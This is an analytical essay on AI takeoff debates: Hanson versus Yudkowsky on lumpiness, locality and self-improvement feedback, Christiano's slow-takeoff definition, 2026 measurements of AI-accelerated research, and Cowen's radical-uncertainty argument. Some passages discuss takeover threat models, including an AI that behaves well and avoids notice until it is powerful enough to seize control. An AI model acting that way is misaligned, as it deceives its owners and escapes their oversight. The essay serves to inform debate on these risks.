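Hanson also offered a more general theory, listing conditions that affect how far the best competitor in any field gets ahead of the others. The lead grows if early wins help a firm win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks if firms need one another's products, if they share technical standards, or if information leaks, which lets rivals copy the leader.

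Hanson thought information had leaked more easily in later transitions than in earlier ones. The form of life that exists on Earth today seems to have wiped out every trace of any other. Farming and industry also changed the world, but they left far more room for latecomers, and he attributed this mainly to the leaks. He expected the same to be true of the next big transition.

Hanson and Yudkowsky used the word "lumpiness" for how far progress comes in a few large discoveries instead of many small ones. Hanson made his most detailed case that AI is not lumpy in 2014, in his response to Bostrom's book. He argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at a wide range of mental tasks. Brains manage this with a large stock of specialised parts that evolution has refined, and programmers have slowly been building up a comparable stock of software. If so, a project could not make the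 whole system vastly more intelligent by improving any single part. It would have to improve thousands of parts, which is more innovation than Hanson thought a project could manage, even one as large as those that built the first nuclear weapons and rockets.

In his years as an AI researcher, Hanson had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures, or overall system designs, make a huge difference. He found that getting many details right mattered more. He also thought a large store of content was much of what a capable system needed, and he titled one of his 2008 posts "I Heart Cyc", after Lenat's database of common-sense facts.

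Hanson illustrated how a new age looks before it begins by imagining someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming, and that it is powerful and involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges himself an industry and waves it about in the town square until everyone bows down. We can now see that this is silly, because industry needed thousands of inventions and exists in thousands of places.

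### Growing faster than everyone else

The other half of the 2014 argument is that a project can take over the world only if it innovates faster than the rest of the world combined. Better software may well make it easier to write even better software, but that would be nearly as true outside the project, where everyone else is also trying as hard as they can.

If the project starts with a millionth of the world's capability, it has to double its capability about twenty more times than the rest of the world does to catch up. To do that in four weeks, it would have to double every day and a half, even if the rest of the world did not grow at all.

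Hanson thought the secrecy meant to give a project its lead would cost too much. Firms that improve a tool usually sell access to it. The sales pay for the next project, and other firms build on the improved tool. A secret project keeps others from using its discoveries but gives up the income it needs to grow.

He allowed one exception, for software copies of human brains that engineers might some day make from detailed scans. He called these emulations, or "ems". An emulation that almost works isn't much use, so the last step in building one could bring a sudden gain. He set that case aside when he discussed ordinary software.

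By April 2023 Hanson put the overall probability of a foom at much less than 1%. He argued that a foom needs a very lumpy advance that also improves a wide range of abilities and that one project keeps secret. He considered each of these rare, and the combination rarer still. The system must also become an agent with its own goals, those goals must change radically as it grows, and its owners must fail to notice.

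These probabilities can't simply be multiplied together, because the conditions aren't independent. An AI that found a much better way to improve itself would probably improve sharply at many abilities at once, which would meet the first two conditions together. If the jump took only weeks, keeping it secret for long enough would be fairly easy. The probability of all the conditions holding is still lower than that of any one of them, but it need not be tiny.

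Hanson and his critics argued most usefully about whether an AI's owners would notice its early growth. In the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he pointed out that a superintelligence exists only after the foom, so its cunning can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control the growth that came before. A commenter answered that no cunning was necessary, because AI companies had no good measure of which abilities are dangerous and nothing that would automatically halt a training run if a system acquired them. Hanson replied that firms track their revenue closely and would soon investigate if unhappy customers were leaving. The commenter didn't expect an AI with bad intentions to annoy customers before its takeover had succeeded.

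Hanson's argument is strong for AIs that fail visibly, because the firm and its customers bear most of the harm, but it is much weaker for an AI that behaves well until it becomes powerful.

### What a shared takeoff would look like

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson expected many organisations to supply many AIs, with the best system in each area facing rivals that are nearly as good. He expected competition and the law to push firms to make AIs that behave as their customers want. Change may be very rapid, he wrote, but "fast" has not meant "lumpy" in the past, even in the industrial revolution.

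He also thought that people already live with superintelligences: large firms and governments, which can do mental work far beyond any individual. In his view, we mostly keep them under control, with difficulty, because they compete with one another. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* partly accepts the comparison but objects that future AIs will be far more intelligent than any organisation, so our modest success in controlling organisations is little evidence that we could control AIs.

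Hanson thought it possible, though not the most likely outcome, that AI would take over most work fairly suddenly. People who owned AIs, or the hardware, energy and land that AIs need, would do well. Almost everyone else would lose most of their wealth, including the ability to earn a living wage, and without enough charity most humans might starve. He proposed that people buy insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of those assets, but only if AI suddenly took most jobs. He preferred this to a basic income funded by local taxes, because the new wealth might all be in other countries. The plan relies on the law to protect human property after AIs do most of the work.

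### AIs as descendants

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson also asked why people should be more afraid of AIs with different values than of their own descendants with different values. He gave three premises: anthropologists have shown that human culture is very malleable; cultures have changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy over the past 100,000 years; and technology and the economy will probably change more than fifty times faster within the next century or so, as his work on growth modes suggests.

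It follows that our descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and habits, even if nobody builds an AI. At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. People alive today could come into conflict with more powerful descendants who don't share their values. Hanson wrote that the default human future was never going to be aligned, in the AI safety sense of the word.

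Hanson compared this future with a foom and found three differences. The AIs would be made of metal and mathematics instead of flesh. The change would come faster, which he thought implausible. And a single victorious AI would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans than a world of competing successors would. The third is a large concession, since it is much of what worries Yudkowsky. But Hanson added that humans could not count on keeping their property in a fast-changing human world either.

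Hanson concluded that much of the fear of AI is fear of the future in general, which chatbots have suddenly made vivid. He thought that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming, and that the public did roughly this with nuclear energy. He thought that if people now vote to stop AI, they may stop the next big change too, until progress ends. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* reproduces an earlier passage in which he likened worries about AI to worries about letting in too many immigrants or giving the young too much freedom to question tradition.

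In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson went further and argued that AIs will literally be our descendants. He defined a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them shape their own behaviour and that of their descendants. For at least ten thousand years, he wrote, most human genes in this sense have been cultural. People are now training AIs to express traits such as laughter, friendship, law and democracy, and those AIs will pass them on to the AIs they help to build. In Hanson's view, someone who fights AIs because they are strange is making an evolutionary mistake.

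He compared the fear of AI to a proposal to keep everyone on Earth in case space settlers one day outnumber everyone else and kill them. He argued that before any settlers exist, nobody has an evolutionary reason to favour one kind of descendant over another.

The appeal to natural selection is the weakest part of this argument. Selection doesn't favor contraception either, and few people think that is a reason to give it up. Without the appeal, the argument is an empirical claim that AIs will inherit enough of human culture to count as heirs.

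### Replies to the descendants argument

*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* argues that the case for doom proves too much. It describes that case as the claim that nobody can predict what a mind will want long after its training, just as nobody could have predicted from evolution that humans would like ice cream. The same reasoning applies to any descendants who change, so it would condemn human descendants too.

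One reply is that humans could not change so much. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts an exchange in which Katja suggests to Hanson that the values which change are mostly means to an end, while a core, such as wanting to be happy, stays much the same. On this view, biology limits how far human values can change, whereas AIs could have any values. Hanson answers that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that the main lesson of anthropology is how much human values can vary.

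Carlsmith instead granted the premise. If human values will drift until our descendants create a world that we would find worthless, even after careful reflection, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to control the drift in humans as well, not a reason to stop worrying about AI. This is the best answer to the charge of proving too much, because it accepts the conclusion that Hanson thought was absurd.

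Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't try to fill the future with people more like themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, since almost any beings, even ones who wanted to maximise suffering, would be glad that nobody gave them different values. The better question is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad if they understood everything. Perhaps Aristotle would be, once someone had persuaded him that slavery is wrong. But that would be moral progress through reasoning, and Hanson denies that reasoning did much to change values.

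Carlsmith still felt uneasy about trying to control what future people value, and credited Hanson with noticing a real problem. Hanson said a worldwide authority that permits only widely approved changes may be worth considering, though he didn't think AI was the underlying reason to want one. So they disagree less on this than the word "descendants" suggests.

Hanson and Carlsmith disagree much more about whether AIs will resemble us at all. Hanson expected AIs to think and act roughly like humans because they would have to fit into jobs designed for humans. Carlsmith thought Hanson was too quick to conclude that AIs that fit into the economy would have human values, since an employee can do a job well for their own reasons.

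A reader made the most common objection in the comments on *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, a post in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson shared an hour-long conversation with Hanson. The reader could accept descendants who repeatedly change sex or have thousands of parents each, but not ones who kill every other sentient being in the galaxy. He argued that Plato might dislike the modern world but would surely prefer it to a universe full of paperclips. Answering a sceptic in the same thread, Aaronson pointed out that humans have displaced less intelligent species and that advanced civilisations have wiped out less advanced ones. He took this as grounds for uncertainty and urgent research, and thought doom was one of several possible outcomes.

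Hanson wrote that biological humans would be slower and less competent than AIs, and culturally distant from them, but would do fine as long as each AI-run venture was only a small part of the world. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that if such a world ever exists, with superhuman AIs in it and humans still alive, the pessimists will already have been wrong about what matters most.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson on this point, arguing that clever people could in principle band together and overpower everyone else, but don't because they want different things and don't think of themselves as a group. AIs might be equally divided, so that future conflicts would set some humans and AIs against others. Someone replied that this argument holds if many of the AIs are reliably aligned, but that if none are, humans might fare no better even if the AIs failed to unite.

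## Does AI progress arrive suddenly and in one place?

Hanson's world of many competing AIs can come about only if no single project gets far ahead first. His disagreement with Yudkowsky depends mainly on whether one would, and that question is easier to test when split into three.

- Lumpiness: does capability arrive in a few large advances or in many small ones?
- Locality: do the gains stay with the project that made them?
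- Feedback: does AI speed up AI research, and does the speed-up keep growing?

Whether AI progress is sudden and whether it happens in one place are separate questions. A huge discovery leaves nobody in charge if rivals copy it within a month, and a lab could get far ahead through small steps that it keeps secret.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Its predecessor had used one neural network to suggest promising moves, another to judge positions, and a search procedure that combined them to look ahead through possible sequences of moves. It had also learned from the games of human experts.

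AlphaGo Zero used a single network and no human games, learning from the rules by playing against itself. On each move, the search looked ahead and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network towards those better moves, which made the next search stronger. After three days of self-play the program was superhuman, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo up to that time. It needed only four of Google's specialised chips to play. Each round of training built on the results of earlier rounds, but the program never changed the way it learned, so this was not recursive self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense.

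Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero's result supported his side. He recalled Hanson doubting that architecture mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised components. DeepMind got a better program by discarding all the knowledge Go players had accumulated over centuries, and it hadn't needed a market of component suppliers. He thought that if nobody else could build the same thing, the reason was either Google's chips or expertise that DeepMind kept to itself.

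Yudkowsky also stressed the speed of the change. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any professional. This happened without any self-improvement, and he admitted that he would have lost money betting against it. He granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own practice. Hanson's side might now argue that the wider world contains facts that even a very fast learner must gather slowly. If so, Yudkowsky wanted them to write that assumption down so that everyone could watch for evidence against it.

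Hanson replied that the dispute was about how fast one system could improve compared with the rest of the world, over a range of tasks as broad as the world economy, and not about single games. Computer science already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more. He argued that most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and that managing the complexity is the hard part. He thought that broad human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, and conceded that neither view could easily be proved wrong.

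Hanson was right that a Go program reveals little about breadth. But DeepMind had made its system stronger by removing parts, which is some evidence that strong systems need not be complicated. A commenter who leaned towards Hanson proposed a better test: a long run of AI systems that became more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson's own tests, listed in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, include large, lumpy innovations that greatly improve a system's performance, important architectural differences between human and other primate brains, and the rate at which American jobs are automated.

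OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) soon provided more data for the commenter's test. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, observed that much of Yudkowsky's post also applied to them. A simple, off-the-shelf design called the transformer, given enormous computing power, beat specialised programs without extra training for those programs' tasks. This was better evidence than Go, because the same network could handle many unrelated tasks.

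### Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) took a position between the two. He expected AI to transform the world quickly, but through continuous acceleration rather than a sudden breakthrough by a small group. He argued that anyone who can build something can usually build a slightly worse version earlier, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would have nearly as large an effect. Weaker systems should therefore have transformed the economy before the most powerful ones arrive. He regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to this pattern.

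He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that someone will build an AI that improves itself slowly before anyone builds one that does so quickly. He also thought the comparison with chimpanzees was weak. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so there was no reason for a slightly worse scientist to appear first, whereas engineers build for usefulness at every stage.

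Christiano's definition makes the disagreement measurable. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. AI Impacts compares this with the definitions in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definitions. The word "slow" can also mislead because a slow takeoff means AI has large effects sooner, while the systems are still fairly weak.

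A simple model shows how dramatic a slow takeoff could be. Suppose AI can replace human labour perfectly, human output stays at 1, and AI output *a* multiplies by *r* every year. Total output doubles within a year once

(1 + r·a) / (1 + a) = 2, so a = 1 / (r − 2)

If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when *a* reaches 1 and AIs produce as much as humans do. Four years earlier, AI output was only 1/81 of human output, so total output has risen from about 1.01 to 2 times human output. A little ordinary human growth completes the four-year doubling, and the takeoff counts as slow, even though AIs go from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling begins when *a* is only 1/8, before any four-year doubling is complete, and the takeoff counts as fast.

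The world economy has grown by about 3% a year in the mid-2020s, which doubles output in roughly 23 years. Doubling it in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Christiano's test therefore has no result yet, and a result may come too late to be useful, because an AI could gain control of something important before it adds much to measured output.

### Hanson against Shapira

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, argued with Hanson for two hours in 2024 to try to continue the 2008 debate. Shapira put P(doom) at around 50%, and Hanson put it below 1%. Shapira was trying to find the cruxes of their disagreement more than to win, and he named two.

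One question was whether a single mind could become vastly better than humans at achieving every kind of goal. Hanson agreed that abilities could far exceed those of present humans, but he doubted that increasing a single quantity called intelligence would achieve this. As in 2008, he attributed humanity's rise to culture, and he added that spreading innovations had usually mattered more for growth than inventing them.

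Shapira answered in his written analysis that a discovery could spread from one part of a giant AI to another in less than a millisecond. That would remove what Hanson considered the main limit on past growth, but only for knowledge the AI already had. An AI that depended on factories, customers and other firms' discoveries would still have to wait for them.

The other crux was whether economic statistics would give enough warning. Hanson said he would watch the share of jobs that AI could do more cheaply than people, and he found it "not at all crazy" that humans would still be better at some jobs in 2100. If the trend changed, he expected to see it in job automation and AI suppliers' revenue over something like five years rather than a weekend.

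Shapira compared this to tigers watching the Industrial Revolution. The tigers would have had decades to notice that humans were growing more powerful, but a species needs hundreds of thousands of years to adapt genetically. Hanson replied that people, unlike animals, have institutions for monitoring threats and coordinating a response. That answers part of the comparison. But Hanson also said little could be done until concrete systems showed concrete problems, so his position depends on having enough time to respond between those problems and a loss of control.

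### Lumps in the record since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into a single score for each AI model. The best model's score should jump at some point if Yudkowsky's "few last changes" mattered most, and climb fairly steadily if Hanson was right.

AI progress has followed straight trend lines, but their slope has changed. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread still active in late 2026, describes a break in mid-to-late 2024. The slope roughly doubled when developers introduced reasoning models, which they train with rewards to work through a problem at length before answering. A single innovation that doubles the pace of a whole field is a bigger lump than Hanson led his readers to expect, though far smaller than the gap between a chimpanzee and a human.

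Anthropic's record may contain a different kind of lump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew a chart of the company's models and saw a substantial jump with Mythos, a new family of larger models, followed by a slope about 1.63 times as steep as before. That reading depends on which models are included, and the chart's makers had argued that a jump alone could not explain the data.

Another measure shows a much sharper break. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, then over N tokens

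loss = −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of the company's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. With loss measured in natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year. Lower is better for both measures. The steeper line covers less than a year.

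A sudden improvement in the measurements can come from many small advances that arrive in the same model. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On gw's account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used spare computing power to scale up several times in quick succession.

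The break in loss also doesn't appear in the broader capability indices. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has hypothesised that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). A simpler difference is that loss covers only pretraining. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also publishes Anthropic's loss curve, notes that loss leaves out the reinforcement learning through which models learn to solve science problems and write code. So a model can become much better at predicting text without becoming better at useful work by the same factor.

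Yudkowsky was right that a fairly simple design could replace much specialised software. Hanson was right that a capable system would need a vast store of content, but he expected programmers to build much of it, whereas neural networks learn it from text. Since 2024, progress in AI capabilities has looked more like the steady accumulation Hanson predicted than the result of a sudden final insight, though its pace has varied more than he expected.

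### How far ahead one lab can get

No single lab has kept the lead, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models near the front. According to nostalgebraist, the 2024 break in the industry's trend was really a break in OpenAI's trend, and it put OpenAI ahead for a while. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, and it then caught up and took the lead. If both companies benefited from the same way of training reasoning models, as nostalgebraist suspects, the advantage stayed with OpenAI for about a year.

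Anyone can also download some strong models. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the weights, the numbers a network has learned in training, so other firms can run or adapt them. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones.

Yudkowsky expected locality mainly because he thought AIs with different architectures could not share what they had learned. That reason is weaker now that the leading developers build on similar networks and a downloaded model contains everything it has learned, in a form that other people's computers can use.

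Hanson did better on this question, but he had expected gains to spread through a broad economy of suppliers. Instead, a few companies that can afford the largest training runs make the leading models, and they still have secrets. When METR studied Anthropic in 2026, the company redacted much of the evidence, explaining that it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks that leaks would help its rivals, as Hanson's theory implies, and that it can prevent some leaks.

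How close the labs are now also depends on the pace of progress. If capability doubles every D months, a rival that is L months behind trails by a factor of 2^(L/D). The table shows what a six-month lag would mean at different speeds. The speeds are illustrative because there is no agreed unit of AI capability.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage with a six-month lag |
|---|---|
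| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 2 weeks | about 8,000 times |

In a faster takeoff, rivals could copy as quickly as they do now and still fall too far behind to catch up. How concentrated AI progress is may depend on whether AI speeds up AI research more than it speeds up copying.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In 2008 this was almost pure speculation. By late 2026 the labs were measuring it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says the company had met its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) for every day of human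 work.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), has newer figures, which The Rundown AI summarises in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In October, agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the gain may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents.

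The agents' abilities are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) contrasts that success rate with 25% on writing complex code for running models. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. When asked about particular ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, they credited people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a step towards Yudkowsky's loop, because an AI has contributed to a better AI's design as well as its code.

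Activity is easier to measure than progress. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in 2026, but it also had much more computing power. The most direct outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

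Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

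METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On the central estimate, progress would have run at about 1.2 times its historical rate without AI help, and AI added the other 0.7. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research in July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

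nostalgebraist doubts this explanation. Nobody attributed OpenAI's similar acceleration in 2024 to coding agents, which were too weak then, so Anthropic may just have adopted the same training methods later. The objection is strong for the start of the acceleration, and METR also thought that other factors had influenced late 2025. It is weaker for the autumn of 2026, when agents were doing a good deal of the research work. The public evidence can't separate the two causes well, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

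Even if METR is right about the doubled pace, a lab that stays at that speed makes only two years of ordinary progress every year. A foom requires each round of better AI to raise the pace again. In Yudkowsky's terms, k has to be above 1, and a single measured speed-up isn't enough to tell whether it is.

OpenAI expects tasks that are hard to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and computing power may also become a tighter limit. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

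1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI did half the work instantly, research would go only twice as fast, but at 90% it could go ten times as fast. Automating the last few tasks adds the most speed, so research could speed up gradually for years and then quickly once AI took over deciding what to try. In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning was still a very small part of what agents did.

Large training runs also slow the loop, and gw cites outside estimates that the biggest take three to four months. The slowest essential step sets the pace, as the delayed neutrons did in Fermi's pile, so a loop that needs a new pretraining run cannot finish a cycle in a day. Better algorithms might shorten the runs, and some improvements need no new pretraining. But for now the loop depends on data centres, experiments and people, as Hanson would have expected, and it is slow enough for outsiders to study.

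Yudkowsky has been more accurate about whether the loop would matter. Engelbart's team had better tools but no clear gain in research speed, while Anthropic probably has both better tools and a clear gain in speed. Hanson has so far been more accurate about how fast the loop would run, since nothing measured in 2026 resembles a jump within weeks or hours.

### What neither side expected

Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a few deep insights, and Hanson imagined a huge collection of specialised programs from many suppliers. Neither predicted that a few rich companies would make broadly capable systems by training one kind of neural network on much of what people have written. They also didn't expect companies to sell such systems to the public for years while the systems' abilities stayed so uneven.

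This uneven progress is awkward for both Yudkowsky and Hanson. In October 2026 OpenAI published new mathematics by an internal model, while its agents still failed at most of the longer research tasks. Yudkowsky had thought that an AI able to do one kind of research at a human level could also learn many other jobs. He had also thought that programmers could not push an AI smoothly past the level of very smart humans without setting off an intelligence explosion, but they seem to have done so in mathematics. He has since acknowledged that scale alone could take AI beyond human level in interesting ways before any foom. Hanson had expected broad competence to arrive last, but it came before AI took over most jobs.

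The next few years could still favour either of them.

| Question | Evidence for Yudkowsky | Evidence for Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Lumpiness | One change in design or training brings several years' worth of progress within weeks | Large gains keep turning out to be many smaller ones |
| Locality | The leading lab's advantage grows with each new model | Rivals keep catching up within months as progress gets faster |
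| Feedback | Research keeps accelerating with computing power and staff held constant | The pace levels off as experiments, chips and human judgement become the limits |

The feedback test is the most informative, because continued acceleration could also turn a small lead into a large one. But it is the hardest for outsiders to run, because a lab would have to hold its computing budget fixed, let successive generations of AI do the research, and publish how much each generation improved the next.

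## Cowen's argument from radical uncertainty and the replies to it

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about takeoff, but both thought people could learn something about it in advance, from economic history or from a theory of intelligence. Cowen doubts that anyone can. His post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published on Marginal Revolution on 27 March 2023, set off that spring's exchange. Cowen argues there from radical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty so deep that no specific long-run scenario deserves much weight.

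### The post of March 2023

Cowen began his argument by claiming that nearly all living Americans have known only a world in which their country is dominant and fairly safe, and in which technology does not change radically. He called this living in a bubble outside history. He wrote that AI was about to end the technological calm, and that Ukraine and Taiwan might end the political calm.

1. Nobody foresaw the long-run effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels. Nobody can foresee those of AI either, though short-term forecasts are possible.
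2. Every specific scenario for AI, including human extinction, is therefore unlikely.
3. It is easier to describe destruction than to describe how a new order would hang together. People who argue about the future at length therefore talk themselves into pessimism.
4. The quiet period is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to keep things as they are.
5. AI offers large benefits, including help with other existential risks and, for Americans, a longer lead over China.
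6. So people should go ahead, or in Cowen's words "take the plunge".

Cowen allowed that AI could destroy humanity, but he called this a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future. He supported work on alignment and had paid for some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme. In May The Free Press republished the essay almost unchanged as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the same week that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned about the technology.

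Cowen uses uncertainty only to set aside the case for doom. He needed a separate argument for going ahead with AI because he had raised an objection himself, asking whether you would board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answered that everyone will soon face radical uncertainty whatever happens with AI, so they may as well gain something from it.

Cowen broke his own rule when he predicted that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad, which is a long-run forecast about a radical technology. His historical example is also less reassuring than he thought. Nobody in 1450 foresaw the scientific revolution or the wars of religion, and Cowen himself listed those wars, along with the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, among the effects of printing. He thought anyone replaying history would still choose the printing press. That is surely right, but people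 survived the wars of religion and could enjoy printing's benefits. If a new technology leaves no survivors, later gains can't make up for the harm.

### Alexander's search for a strong version

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called the argument the "safe uncertainty fallacy", a name that stuck. The fallacy is to conclude that things will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain and we have no idea how it could go. Alexander said people had reasoned the same way for years about when advanced AI would arrive, assuming it was far off because they had no idea when it would come, and then GPT-4 appeared.

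He said he would normally have restated Cowen's case in its strongest form before attacking it, but he couldn't work out what that form was, so he tried three possible versions.

One argument was that things hardly ever kill humanity, so the probability of extinction should stay very low without strong evidence. Alexander asked readers to imagine that astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, but they would not infer that the ship was safe.

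He then considered treating extinction as one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, which would make it about 1% likely. The aliens might be scientists or missionaries. They might want to buy some uranium and leave, or be on their way to colonise Venus. Someone inventive enough could keep adding outcomes until the chance of being killed fell below half a percent.

Finally, he considered a rule of treating anything unproven as impossible. He recalled doctors early in the Covid pandemic who found no studies showing that the new coronavirus spread between people and told the public not to worry, even though they also had no evidence that it couldn't spread.

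Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33% and asked for Cowen's figure. Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 33%, the 5–10% that the median AI researcher had given in a survey, or 1%. Alexander suspected that Cowen liked the phrase because it sounded like both an admission that the risk was real and advice to ignore it.

### Inventions, successor species and hippos

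A probability like the low one in Alexander's first version usually comes from a reference class, the set of past cases chosen to estimate how often something happens. Alexander offered two. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began, and none of them killed everyone. A more intelligent human-like species has also followed a less intelligent one about a dozen times, and each time, he wrote, the newcomer wiped out its predecessor. The first class suggests a risk near 0% and the second a risk near 100%.

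A standard correction for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It turns 0 out of 100 into 1/102, about 1%, and 12 out of 12 into 13/14, about 93%. Even with this correction, the choice of reference class changes the answer by a factor of more than 90.

Neither class fits well. *Australopithecus* did not design *Homo habilis*, and a species can also disappear by evolving into the next one rather than being wiped out. The record of inventions can't show how large the risks were, because any historian alive to count the inventions that killed everyone will find none.

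The blog post *AI risks* proposed another way to sort the cases. It separated things that are dangerous when left to themselves, such as fire, smallpox, asteroids and hippos, from things that are dangerous only when people misuse them, such as knives, opiates and grand pianos. The blogger put AI in the second group because computers had improved enormously without showing any wilfulness. This is a better way to choose a class because it depends on a property that people can check in the systems themselves. But the observation dates from March 2023, and it must remain true of far more capable systems for the argument to work.

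People on LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", and Alexander agreed with them that the only way to win is not to play. He said that choosing a base rate takes as much argument as any other approach to the question, and that Cowen had supplied no such argument. He did not say that base rates are useless.

### Why many scenarios don't make extinction unlikely

Cowen's second premise can be true even if the risk is high. Suppose extinction has a 20% chance, made up of 40 equally likely scenarios, and survival is made up of 160 equally likely scenarios. Each of the 200 scenarios then has a probability of 0.5%. Every specific scenario is "pretty unlikely", as Cowen said, but the chance of extinction is still 20%.

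The mistake comes from comparing one detailed disaster scenario with all other outcomes combined. If every scenario on a list gets equal weight instead, the probability of disaster depends on how the list divides up the future.

| How someone lists the outcomes | Extinction scenarios | Other scenarios | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction and nine alternatives | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| The same list, with extinction split into six causes | 6 | 9 | 40% |
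| The original list, with the alternatives split into 99 | 1 | 99 | 1% |

The world is the same in every row. Alexander made this point when he asked whether "the aliens want to study us" should count as one scenario, just like a story in which their religion requires them to hand out gingerbread every 555 galactic years.

A defender of Cowen could say that perhaps he meant only that nobody should be impressed by a vivid, detailed story, and that he wasn't counting anything. That is good advice, but it also applies to stories in which things go well, and it gives no basis for dividing the probability between good outcomes and bad ones.

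### Cowen's answer to Alexander

Cowen replied on 30 March, in one item of Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He said he was a big fan of Alexander's but called the post a gross misrepresentation. He said Alexander had ignored his critical point, that AI is going ahead anyway, as well as historical reasoning, the argument about China, and what he called Hayek and Knightian uncertainty.

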